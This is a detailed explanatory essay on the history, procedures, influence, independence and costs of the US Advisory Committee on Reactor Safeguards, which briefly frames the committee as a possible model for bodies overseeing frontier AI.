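# The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a model for AI oversight bodies

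## What is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and how does it review a reactor?

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a group of at most 15 outside experts who review the safety of nuclear reactors in the United States. They work part-time and advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that has licensed and inspected the country's civilian reactors since 1975. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, the committee is independent of the agency's engineers and reports directly to the commissioners who head the agency.

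Since 1957, federal law has required the committee to review each application to build or run a power reactor and to make its report public. The report is only advisory, so the commissioners can issue a license despite an unfavorable one, but the report will already be on the record. The committee comes up in debates about overseeing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because it gives public advice but has no veto. Most of this arrangement originated in a dispute in 1956.

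### Before the statute

The committee is older than the NRC. Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), which Mazuzan and Walker wrote as NRC historians, describes how it worked. Teller thought a single bad reactor accident would do too much harm for the nuclear industry to learn safety from its accidents, as industries usually do. So the committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst accident they could and to build in equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

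Some people disliked this. The first engineer on the committee believed safeguards should be based on experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting. Teller's friends called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

By 1948 the members also had a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed. They assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would escape from a reactor with no containment building, and arrived at

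exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat would need one mile on every side. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need about 17 miles. Even in these years, the AEC did not ask the committee to weigh safety against the agency's other aims, and kept that question for itself.

The AEC added a second group in 1950, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to look at matters such as population density, floods and earthquakes around a site. The two groups' work overlapped, and in July 1953 the agency merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

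A year later Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and the part-time members began to have too little time for the work. Mazuzan and Walker count seven full meetings between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, compared with twenty in the six years from 1947 to 1953. The AEC therefore hired a full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards. Since then, both agency staff and the outside committee have reviewed the important applications.

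### The Fermi permit, 1956

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a construction permit for a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It would need a separate operating license before running the plant, which it would name after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A fast breeder makes new fuel as it runs, and this one would use liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant. Experience with the type was limited and not very encouraging. In November 1955 the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder, EBR-I, had partly melted. Under some conditions EBR-I's reaction sped up as the core got hotter, and nobody had clearly established why.

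The committee met on 3 June, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its conclusions to the AEC's general manager three days later. The members had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe at the site. But they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without hazard to the public, and they doubted the company could get that information before the planned start. They urged the AEC to expand its own breeder research.

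All the members had agreed to the letter, though some were more worried than others. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff that the members differed over how far the proposed experiments would settle the matter. He put his own confidence at about 95 percent and some colleagues' as low as 50 percent. He also wrote that the committee's duty was to take the most conservative view of the hazard, and that the commissioners should then decide what probability of an accident they would accept.

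The AEC regarded the letter as an internal paper, but it came out more or less by accident at a budget hearing. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the reactor's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the commissioners had not yet ruled on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisory committee's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee to show why the AEC needed more research money. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of senators and representatives. The AEC had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" but had not told it about the letter.

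Anderson demanded the report. The AEC sent it on 13 July and asked the Joint Committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", but the Joint Committee sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for a copy. The AEC refused, saying that disclosure would damage the independence of its staff and advisers and make their advice less valuable.

Meanwhile the company promised many of the tests that the committee had asked for, and AEC staff recommended the permit because the open problems looked solvable in time. Mazuzan and Walker date the commissioners' vote to Thursday, 1 August, but that Thursday was 2 August, the date given in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026). At the meeting, Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its view. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted no. The other three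 commissioners present voted yes. One of them, Harold Vance, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied on safety. He had the word "conditional" added to this one, since the company would have to resolve the doubts before it could operate the reactor. Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, but his colleagues declined.

A week later McCullough told the other members that in his opinion the AEC had not gone against their advice, since the permit was tied to the research they wanted. The popular account, in which the AEC simply overrode its experts, is therefore a little too strong. But the AEC had plainly kept the advice from the people it concerned. Congress could have the report only in confidence, and the governor could not have it at all. In October, after three labor unions had challenged the permit, the commissioners learned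 that their licensing director, Harold Price, had given the company a copy in June. The AEC released the report on 9 October and called its earlier request for confidentiality a mistake. The unions did not stop construction, and the finished reactor suffered a partial fuel meltdown in 1966.

### What Congress wrote into law

Anderson wanted a rule that would not depend on the AEC's goodwill, and he had the Joint Committee's staff study the agency's licensing procedures. The AEC objected to publishing the advisory committee's reports mainly because it thought publication would discourage candor. Price thought the members would write less frankly for the public, and Commissioner Willard Libby feared that qualified people would leave if their individual positions became known. When McCullough telephoned the members that autumn, they agreed to let the Joint Committee see the reports it had requested,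 but most did not want this to become regular practice.

The congressional staff answered in a March 1957 study. As Bowen and colleagues summarize it, the staff thought it unreasonable to suppose that experts would change the substance of a finding merely because others would read it. The staff added that a published report would give people at a public hearing something to cross-examine, and that if the AEC valued the committee's evaluations, the public had equal cause to see them. Both sides were predicting how experts would behave, since nobody had yet tried regular publication. But the Fermi affair had weakened the AEC's case, because it is hard to argue that secrecy is needed for frank advice when the applicant already has the advice.

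Anderson also had leverage because the AEC and the industry badly wanted the Price-Anderson bill, which provided government cover for reactor accident costs beyond what private insurers would bear. He attached his provisions on the committee to that bill, and the AEC accepted them rather than risk the bill.

During the House debate, Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment forbidding the AEC to issue a license whenever the committee reported against it, which he said "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House rejected the amendment overwhelmingly, so the committee's lack of a veto was a deliberate choice. President Eisenhower signed the law on 2 September 1957.

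Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act now define the committee. Section 29 (*42 USC 2039*) limits it to 15 members, whom the commissioners appoint to four-year terms. The members choose their own chair and are paid by the day. They review safety studies and license applications, and advise on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. Section 182b requires the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor or testing facility, at both the construction permit and operating license stages, whether or not the commissioners ask. The committee's report becomes part of the application record and is public except for classified material.

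The AEC read the 1957 law as covering amendments too, so even small changes to a permit or license went to the committee. By 1961, studies by the staffs of the AEC and the Joint Committee had found this wasteful. In 1962 Congress kept the review mandatory for new reactors but let the commissioners decide which amendments to send to the committee. A lawyer for General Electric had argued that the committee should decide, because it could hardly serve as a check on the staff if the staff's own agency chose which amendments it reviewed.

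When Congress broke up the AEC under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, it moved the committee intact to the new NRC, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. The committee was by then also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which sets rules on openness and balance for committees that advise the US government. The agency's regulations added work that the committee's own statute does not mention. The NRC's *MD 9.3 Organization and Functions, Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023) lists reviews of standard reactor designs, early site permits and license renewals, among others. Since 2025, the agency has been cutting the list back to the statutory minimum under a presidential order.

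### The steps of a review

NRC staff, the agency's full-time engineers and reviewers, first examine the applicant's documents and write up their findings in a safety evaluation report. The committee works mainly from an advanced draft of that report and from presentations by the staff and the applicant.

Subcommittees prepare for the full committee's review. Each reactor design has a lead member, and the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (January 2026) lists leads for 14 designs or groups of designs. Subcommittee meetings may begin before the staff's draft is complete, and the number of meetings depends on how much is new. Bowen and colleagues count five subcommittee meetings and about 53 hours for Hermes, a Kairos Power test reactor, compared with three meetings and about 19 hours for its successor, Hermes 2, which is of the same design type.

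Under the ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026), a subcommittee can gather information and recommend a course of action, but it cannot speak for the committee. The matter therefore goes to a meeting of the full committee. A quorum is a majority of the current members, and any major decision needs at least that many votes in favor. The members draft their report, often called a letter, at the meeting, normally in open session. NRC staff and the applicant may check the draft for trade secrets and factual errors but may not comment on its substance. A member who disagrees and cannot persuade the others may append comments, which colleagues may sign.

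NRC staff then reply to the committee, stating what they will change in response to any recommendations or why they think no change is needed, and issue the final safety evaluation report. For example, when a utility sought early approval of a site at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the committee wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the nearby river. The staff asked the applicant for more analysis and put the answer in their final report.

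If the staff and the committee still disagree, the commissioners decide. They also make the final licensing decision, after an environmental review and any hearings. The committee only advises, so the 1956 vote would still be lawful today, provided that the committee's report was public.

The committee's review is useful mainly because it differs from the staff's. Bowen and colleagues describe the staff's work as largely a compliance check, in which specialists compare the parts of an application with the NRC's rules. The committee works from the top down and asks whether the plant as a whole is safe, including where the specialists' subjects overlap.

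When the committee reviewed the small reactor designed by NuScale, for example, it asked whether water with too little boron could collect in the vessel during some accidents and restart the chain reaction when it reached the core. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps to keep the reaction down. The question involved chemistry, emergency cooling and reactor physics, and it was one of several the committee identified that spanned chapters of the staff's report. Nourbakhsh reports in *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), an article in the magazine *Nuclear News*, that NuScale changed the design as a result.

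Each source has an author with some stake in the matter. Nourbakhsh is an adviser on the committee's staff, and Meserve, the third author of the other report, is a former chairman of the NRC. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, disagrees with them and says the committee's reviews are often redundant. That is a fair criticism for reactors that copy an approved design, and Bowen and colleagues largely accept it.

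### Members and meetings

The members come from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. The committee tries to cover the subjects that a reactor's safety depends on, from nuclear fuel and high-temperature materials to earthquakes, digital controls and the behavior of human operators. The commissioners can reappoint a member any number of times, but a chair may serve no more than two one-year terms in a row. The members elect the chair by secret ballot and draw lots if the vote stays deadlocked.

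Members are special government employees, a category of temporary federal worker, and may work no more than 130 days in any 365. Most have had careers in the field they now judge, so conflicts of interest can arise. The bylaws bar members from reviewing their own earlier work. A member with a conflict may ask questions and correct facts but should not praise or criticize the work under review. The final report notes which members recused themselves.

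Committee members can give at most half a working year to the job, so a permanent office with its own executive director supports them. In fiscal year 2023, the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff supported 12 members. These support staff are NRC employees, so the committee's independence from the agency's staff depends on reporting lines.

Most meetings are open, and anyone may ask to make a statement. Bowen and colleagues found that over four recent fiscal years, 54.9 percent of meetings were fully open, 38.4 percent were partly closed, and 6.7 percent were fully closed. The partly closed meetings were usually closed to discuss a company's proprietary information. The other common reason for closing a meeting is to discuss classified or security-sensitive material.

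The law now requires less of this openness. In April 2025, a notice from the NRC (2025) still placed both full committee and subcommittee meetings under FACA. In July the agency replaced it with *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* (NRC, 2025), which keeps only full committee meetings under that law. The agency made the change to fit an executive order that brings its draft rules under White House review. FACA permits exempting subcommittee meetings because the full committee always reviews subcommittee recommendations. But the committee held 47 subcommittee meetings and 10 full committee meetings in fiscal year 2023, so much of the detailed questioning happens in meetings that FACA no longer covers. The NRC still announces subcommittee meetings at least ten days ahead and takes public comments, now under its own policy. Members may also meet NRC staff without public notice to discuss unreleased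 drafts.

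## Has the committee's advice made reactors safer, and what did it miss?

The committee's advice has changed individual reactors and some federal rules, and these changes have generally improved safety. It is much harder to say how many accidents they prevented. The committee also overlooked some risks. In the 1960s its members worried that a large pipe would suddenly rupture, but the worst accident at an American power plant began with a small leak.

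### Early advice that changed a design or a rule

In the late 1950s the city of Piqua, Ohio, wanted a small reactor that would use an organic liquid instead of water to carry heat and slow neutrons. The first site was urban and had no empty zone around it. The ACRS found that wind and water there would not safely disperse a radioactive release. The organic liquid could also burn, and a xylene boiler for removing leftover heat made the fire hazard worse. In November 1958 the city and the builder, Atomics International, offered a site farther from people and better containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails.

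The following May the ACRS (1959) accepted the new site, provided that the builder put up the containment it had described and cut the leakage rate to an acceptable level. In July it concluded that the reactor could go ahead on those conditions. Bowen and colleagues credit the committee with the stronger containment. That seems fair, although the applicant, perhaps expecting an objection, had offered to improve the containment before the committee made that a condition.

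The Connecticut Yankee plant had a larger reactor, and its site did not meet the AEC's distance criteria. The ACRS (1963) accepted the site but said that safety there would have to depend on proven engineered safeguards. In 1964 the committee raised a hazard that earlier reviews had not singled out, the ejection of a control rod. Control rods limit the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. If the housing around a rod broke, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the rod out, and power in that part of the core would surge almost at once.

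The committee called for a study of such accidents. According to Nourbakhsh's article in Nuclear News, this led designers of large reactors either to limit how much of the reaction any one rod held back or to add a mechanical restraint. The restraint became the usual approach in boiling water reactors.

Another report from 1964 looks better in hindsight. A utility wanted to build a reactor at Malibu, on the California coast, and experts disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach. The committee left that question open and advised waterproofing the emergency power supply and putting it high up, so that the plant could still cool its core after losing outside power. Opponents stopped the project, so the advice was never used there. The advice was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup power and three reactor cores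 melted.

The committee's advice on emergency planning changed the rules for every plant. As reactors grew, the members became less sure that containment would always hold, and they began to ask what would happen outside the plant if it failed. In 1966 they reported that emergency planning had received too little attention. The AEC then studied existing plans and procedures, and eventually added minimum requirements for emergency plans to its regulations.

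### NuScale and Palisades

The committee's review of NuScale's small reactor is the best recent example of it pursuing one hazard over many years. The reactor has no pumps to move water through its core. Instead, hot water rises through the middle of a tall vessel, cools near the top and sinks down an outer channel. In some accidents, the water level drops and water boils in the core. The steam leaves most of the dissolved boron behind, so it condenses into nearly pure water, which can collect in the outer channel.

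The pure water does no harm while it stays there, and the core holds more boron than usual. But if the level recovers or circulation resumes, the pure water can flow into the core. It slows neutrons as well as borated water does but absorbs far fewer of them. If the control rods cannot make up the difference, the chain reaction restarts in a reactor thought to be shut down.

NuScale applied for certification of its design in December 2016. Bowen and colleagues count 40 full committee and subcommittee meetings on NuScale between 2016 and 2020, some before the application arrived, and 27 related reports. In 2020 the committee concluded that the reactor could be built and run without undue risk to the public. It also listed several issues that might matter for risk and asked to look at them again later. These positions are largely compatible, because certification approves a standard design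 and a utility would still need a license before running an actual plant.

In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with each module producing 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50. The committee found that the company's design changes dealt with boron dilution and the return of the chain reaction. NuScale had also supplied a summary of tests, including tests of certain valves. The committee recommended approval.

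This is good evidence that the committee had influence, since it identified the problem, kept it open and later checked the solution, but weaker evidence of how much danger the redesign removed. NuScale was already reworking the reactor to increase its power, and the NRC would have reviewed the new version anyway.

The Palisades plant in Michigan is an example of the committee's public work. The plant closed in May 2022, and its owner then decided to restart it, though no closed American nuclear plant had ever restarted. One concern was cracking in the steam generator's thin tubes, which separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that makes steam for the turbine.

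The committee discussed the restart at a public meeting on 3 September 2025, and people from Michigan called in with their worries. It then reported that the restart plan was sound. It added that conditions specific to Palisades might have made the cracking more common, advised NRC staff on how to resolve the issue, and said it would follow the plant's first period of operation. Bowen and colleagues present the episode as an example of building public confidence. Residents could speak to the experts before the committee reported, but the episode doesn't show that their calls changed its advice.

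An earlier review is a clearer sign that the committee considers outside criticism. An academic at Duke University raised several concerns while the committee was reviewing the Westinghouse AP1000 design in the early 2000s. The committee examined one of the technical points and decided that Westinghouse's figures were conservative enough.

### The meltdown letter of 1966

By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering reactors much larger than those already running, and the committee began to doubt that containment buildings would hold in the worst accidents. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992) traces the argument through the AEC's records.

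A large fracture in the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core, could drain the coolant and disable the safety systems, but reactor designers had thought this too unlikely to guard against. In November 1965 the committee approved a second reactor at Dresden, about forty miles from Chicago, and also wrote to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, about vessels in general. The members wanted better inspection and designs that would limit the harm if a vessel did break, especially for plants near cities. The AEC released the letter with a statement of its own, which it had never done before. The industry was openly hostile, and one of its representatives complained, "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine."

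The AEC acted on the first half of this advice. Its staff wrote detailed criteria for making and testing vessels, published them in 1967 over the industry's objections, and used them to judge applications. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually adopted several of the measures. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied with progress on the vessels themselves.

Walker writes that the staff "largely ignored" the second half, the committee's advice on design changes to guard against vessel failure or core melt. They argued that any safety feature required near a city had to apply to every plant, and they did not intend to approve city sites soon anyway. Their agency also wanted nuclear power to grow quickly, but Walker thinks this explains less of the disagreement than the dispute over siting does.

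Core meltdown became the larger issue in the summer of 1966, when the committee was reviewing a third Dresden reactor and a second one at Indian Point, north of New York City. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel could melt through the vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment building. Engineers called this the China syndrome. Smaller reactors had seemed safe from it, but the newer ones produced more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings to match.

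The manufacturers responded by improving the emergency cooling. General Electric added a system to flood the core, and Westinghouse offered two flooding systems and a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel. Neither company had a proven way to deal with a core that had melted. The committee decided to approve both plants while sending the AEC a strongly worded letter. In the draft, the members asked for more reliable emergency cooling and for ways to make a reactor withstand a meltdown if that cooling failed. They wanted both well developed within two years.

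The committee never sent the letter. At a meeting on 8 September 1966, the commissioners asked the committee to hold it back because they feared that it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public", some of whom already opposed Indian Point. Seaborg also worried about the effect on the industry. He proposed a task force on core melting and emergency cooling, and asked the committee to wait for its findings.

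Some members protested that they had supported the two plants on the understanding that the letter would be sent. Most thought the task force was a good idea and did not want to help critics who called the committee overcautious. The AEC persuaded the committee to withhold a safety warning less than ten years after Congress had made the committee's reports public. The 1957 rule covered reports on applications, but this was a general letter.

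The committee still raised the subject in a letter on safety research that it sent to Seaborg on 12 October (ACRS, 1966). It asked for work on molten fuel and for reactor concepts that could cope with a ruptured cooling system and failed emergency cooling. The letter covered many of the same issues, but it presented them as research topics and not as a warning about the plants the AEC was licensing.

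The task force had six members from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Its chairman, William Ergen, told the committee that this membership might make the report too optimistic. In October 1967 the task force nevertheless acknowledged that a meltdown could breach containment, which no official body had said publicly before. It trusted existing emergency cooling and recommended only a small effort on surviving a meltdown. The AEC published the report with a press release that did not mention its findings.

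In February 1968 the committee told Seaborg it was disappointed by how little there was on new designs, and again urged a vigorous research program. Nourbakhsh credits the committee and the task force with prompting important later research, including the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first major attempt to calculate the probability of severe reactor accidents.

### The fuel melting at Fermi

On 5 October 1966, four weeks after the meeting about the letter, fuel melted in the Fermi reactor, the plant whose permit had caused the dispute of 1956. By then the committee had changed its mind about the plant, so the accident does not prove that it had been right all along. The ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) stated that new data had removed the committee's earlier reservations. Since the dispute, several fast reactors had run in Britain, the Soviet Union and the United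 States, and engineers understood much better how such reactors behaved as they heated up. The committee approved operation at very low power in 1962 and at up to 200 megawatts of heat in November 1964.

The accident also had a different cause from the ones the members had worried about. Late in the design, engineers had added zirconium liners below the core to spread out the fuel if the core ever melted. Two pieces came loose, and the sodium coolant carried them up against the bottom of the core, where they blocked its flow. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the blockage at about 97 percent for the two damaged fuel assemblies. About 40 percent of one and 25 percent of the other melted. Very little radioactivity spread, and Walker does not consider the accident a serious threat to the public.

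The company drew criticism afterward for leaving the zirconium pieces off its construction drawings, and a reviewer relying on those drawings would not have known about them. Later warnings came from the running plant. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the rest in June 1966 and 40 to 47 percent hotter in August. The operators suspected faulty instruments, moved some fuel around and started up again. A part-time committee that reviews applications is badly placed to notice such warnings.

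In the ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), the members supported a restart after the company had fitted guards at the coolant inlets.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out through it. The emergency cooling started as designed, but an instrument seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut the flow back. About half of the core melted, but the containment held.

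The meltdown debate of the 1960s had mostly concerned accidents in which a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, and the emergency cooling worked until operators turned it down. One of the committee's consultants, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out before the accident how a small leak could mislead operators about the water level. His analysis reached the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, in 1978, but no warning based on it reached the plant's operators.

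President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, criticized the NRC for focusing so much on licensing plants that it neglected overall safety. When a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and keep licensing plants without solving it. The commission's example was a reactor that fails to shut down quickly after a routine disturbance. According to Nourbakhsh, a consultant to the committee first raised this problem in January 1969, and the committee soon asked applicants to study it. Ten years later the NRC had still not resolved it, and the committee had no way to make it do so.

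In *Commission Recommendations*, Kemeny and his colleagues on the President's Commission proposed keeping the committee and giving it "a strengthened role". They wanted its members to stay part-time, because full-time federal jobs might compromise their independence and quality. They also proposed giving the committee a legal right to intervene in licensing hearings, as an NRC paper on the inquiry's effects noted.

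The NRC's response was modest. According to the NRC's *Strengthen the Role of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the agency planned to seek a law ending the committee's compulsory reviews, presumably so that the committee could choose where to spend its time. The statute still requires those reviews. The committee agreed in January 1980 that its role should be stronger, and in April 1981 the NRC changed its rules to give the committee a part in making safety regulations.

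### Reading the 85 percent figure

The committee reported that the NRC had implemented, or would implement, about 85 percent of the committee's fiscal year 2023 recommendations in full and the rest in part. Taken literally, this means the NRC rejected none of that year's recommendations outright, which is very different from the 1960s.

Bowen and colleagues take the 85 percent figure as a sign that the committee gives useful advice. It may be, but the committee is reporting on its own success, and a minor clarification counts as much as a demand for new tests. An advisory body could reach 85 percent by being persuasive or by asking mostly for things the staff were happy to do. Some of the committee's advice does ask for very little. It recommended staff action in only one of six early site permit reviews since 2000, and it recommended both of the recent Hermes construction permits without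 any change to the staff's safety evaluation report.

The staff may also sometimes give in to the committee. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, NRC staff and commissioners. Most wanted narrower reviews focused on safety. The report, which was written for a group that promotes advanced reactors, recommends a culture in which staff feel able to object when the committee raises points that do not matter for safety. If staff do not feel able to object now, some of the 85 percent reflects deference. A more informative count would include the content of each recommendation, its cost and whether the staff had resisted it.

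Even that would not tell us how many accidents the committee has prevented. We would need to compare the reactors it reviewed with similar ones licensed without its review, and there are none because the review is mandatory. License amendments that the commissioners choose not to refer to the committee are a poor substitute, because the commissioners presumably refer the ones that worry them most. Severe accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison.

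The committee's letters do not show all of its influence either. The NRC noted in a compilation of the letters that members also work through direct contact with agency staff, companies, laboratories and universities. An applicant who expects a hard question may fix the problem before anyone writes it down. But the staff might have found some of the same problems without the committee's help. The NuScale and Connecticut Yankee cases make it quite likely that the committee has made some reactors safer, but nobody can reliably quantify the effect.

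## How independent is the committee, and what does its review cost?

The committee is fairly well protected from influence by NRC staff and less well protected from influence by the industry. Its main protection from the commissioners is the law requiring them to send it every application for a new power reactor, and it has almost no protection of its own from the White House. Critics say its reviews delay licenses and repeat the staff's work. The available figures suggest that the reviews usually take a small share of licensing time, but nobody has published their full cost.

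### Staff, industry, commissioners and the White House

The committee reports to the commissioners, so the engineers whose findings it examines have no authority over it. But it still depends on their agency, the NRC. Its support staff are NRC employees who may later want other jobs there. According to Bowen and colleagues, about $4 million of the committee's $5.4 million budget in fiscal year 2023 paid for these staff, and only $836,000 paid the members. The members also rely heavily on the agency staff's own draft.

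The recusal rules are the committee's main protection from industry influence. Applicants also don't pay the committee directly, because it charges its costs to general lines of the NRC's budget. But recusal applies only to particular projects, so it doesn't address an outlook that members may share after long careers in the field.

The commissioners have much more power over the committee, because they appoint its members and control its budget. The Atomic Energy Act gives members four-year terms but has no provision on removing them. American courts have usually held that a power to appoint includes a power to remove unless Congress says otherwise, so the commissioners could probably dismiss a member early. They could also leave seats empty, because the law sets no minimum size. The committee had 14 members in fiscal year 2017, 10 in 2020 and 12 in 2023.

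However, the commissioners cannot lawfully license a new power reactor without a committee report, and they cannot keep an unclassified report secret. These two requirements probably protect the committee better than its members' terms of office do, because commissioners who want to avoid criticism can weaken the committee over several years but cannot skip an upcoming review.

For decades the NRC's independence shielded the committee from the White House. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump issued in February 2025, put the actions of independent agencies under White House review for consistency with the president's priorities. Trump also fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without cause, and other commissioners have told Congress they worry about further firings. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies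 (Daily Energy Insider, *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, 2026). A president who wanted a less critical committee could therefore replace the commissioners, who could then replace the committee's members.

The White House has already put some pressure on the NRC's decisions. Bowen and colleagues write that an administration staffer reportedly told the agency to "rubber stamp" reactors whose designs the Department of Energy had already licensed. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress and said he had pushed back.

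Executive Order 14215 also restricts sharing the text of draft rules, which the committee reviews and would normally discuss in public, so the NRC stopped holding subcommittee meetings under FACA in 2025. The committee has kept at least some access to drafts. In July 2026 it sent the NRC's chairman a letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2026), about a large revision of the agency's rules. Members did some of their preparation for the letter in closed subcommittee sessions, so the public missed some of the questioning.

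### How much time the reviews take

The Nuclear Energy Institute, quoted by Bowen and colleagues, calls the committee's reviews "lengthy" and a "high administrative burden on the industry for low safety value". It wants to end them for combined licenses, which cover construction and operation, when the NRC has already approved the design. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, would go further and limit the committee to novel, safety-significant issues that the NRC assigns. Idaho National Laboratory would eliminate mandatory review.

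In 1957 few people in government knew much about reactors, and the AEC needed outside help. The critics' best argument is that the NRC has since built up that expertise itself, as the office of Congresswoman Diana Harshbarger points out in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*.

Bowen and colleagues looked at applications since 2000 to check the complaint that the committee causes delay. They measured the time from the staff's advanced draft safety evaluation to the committee's report. They treat that time as roughly the minimum that the committee adds. An early site permit approves a location before a company applies to build there.

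| Application | Draft to committee report | Whole process | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (average of 6) | 2.4 months | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licenses (average of 8) | 2.5 months | 85 months | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | 3.1 months | about 24 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 1.4 months | about 14 months | 9.8% |

Bowen and colleagues put the committee's share of licensing time at 3 to 11 percent, but that is a range of averages. At Grand Gulf, where the committee wanted more analysis of explosions on the river, they put it at 16 to 24 percent. The higher figure apparently includes the 3.7 months that the staff then took to finish their report. Some of that time would have passed anyway, since the staff took an average of 2.7 months at the other five sites, where the committee made no recommendations.

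They also say their averages include the staff's responses to the committee, but the percentages match only the step before the committee's report. For combined licenses, the staff took another 1.4 months on average to respond. Adding this raises the committee's share from 2.9 to about 4.6 percent, which is still small.

It is harder to tell how often the committee delayed applicants. For four of the combined licenses, the staff's final safety report came about two months after the committee's report. For the other four it took six to eight months, and the difference was unrelated to whether the committee had recommended action. The staff evidently had other work to finish. Applicants also caused delays. At North Anna in Virginia, the utility switched to a different reactor in 2010 and back in 2013. But the staff published their final report on Hermes 2 only two days after the committee's,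 so they were probably waiting for it.

The committee's share of the total time also depends on how long the rest of the process takes. President Trump's May 2025 order on the NRC allows at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor, and a 2.5-month committee step would take up about 14 percent of that. So the complaint about delay will get stronger as the NRC speeds up, unless the committee speeds up too. It has already sped up somewhat. Its step took less than half as long for Hermes 2 as for Hermes. After reviewing eight license renewals, the committee also dropped the subcommittee meeting for renewals and shortened the full committee's session, which cut the time applicants and staff spent with it by two-thirds.

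### What a review costs

The committee does not publish the cost of individual reviews, so Bowen and colleagues divided its annual operating costs by the number of reports it wrote. For fiscal year 2023 the sum is

$5.4 million ÷ 22 reports ≈ $245,000 per report

By the same calculation, the committee spent about $183,000 per report in 2020 ($5.5 million for 30 reports). Its spending hardly changed between those years, but it wrote fewer reports.

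The average covers reviews that vary widely in size. A review of a standard reactor design can take dozens of meetings, while a report on a single technical topic may need only two. Skipping one review would save much less than $245,000, at least at first, because most of the budget pays for permanent staff.

The largest omission is the time that applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for meetings and answering the committee's questions. The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, but the hours do not appear to be public. Bowen and colleagues think these costs may equal or exceed the committee's own. If the two were equal, the average report would cost about $490,000. Bowen and colleagues ask the NRC to publish the staff hours if it has them, which seems an easy way to improve this argument.

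These figures don't show whether the reviews are redundant. When a combined license application is for a copy of an approved reactor, NRC regulations already limit the committee's review to what is specific to that application, such as the site. The complaint of redundancy is weakest for reactors cooled by sodium, helium or molten salt, because NRC staff have little recent experience with them.

### Who should choose what the committee reviews?

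Since the 1970s, Congress has had two opposite answers to the question of who should decide which reviews, if any, the committee skips.

Congress adopted neither of two bills that would have ended the committee's mandatory review of applications. The AEC sent the first, HR 13484, in 1974, when applications were arriving much faster than before and it wanted to streamline its reviews. That bill would have let the commissioners decide which applications the committee saw. A year later the new NRC sent the second, introduced as S. 1717 and HR 7002, which would have let the committee decide for itself.

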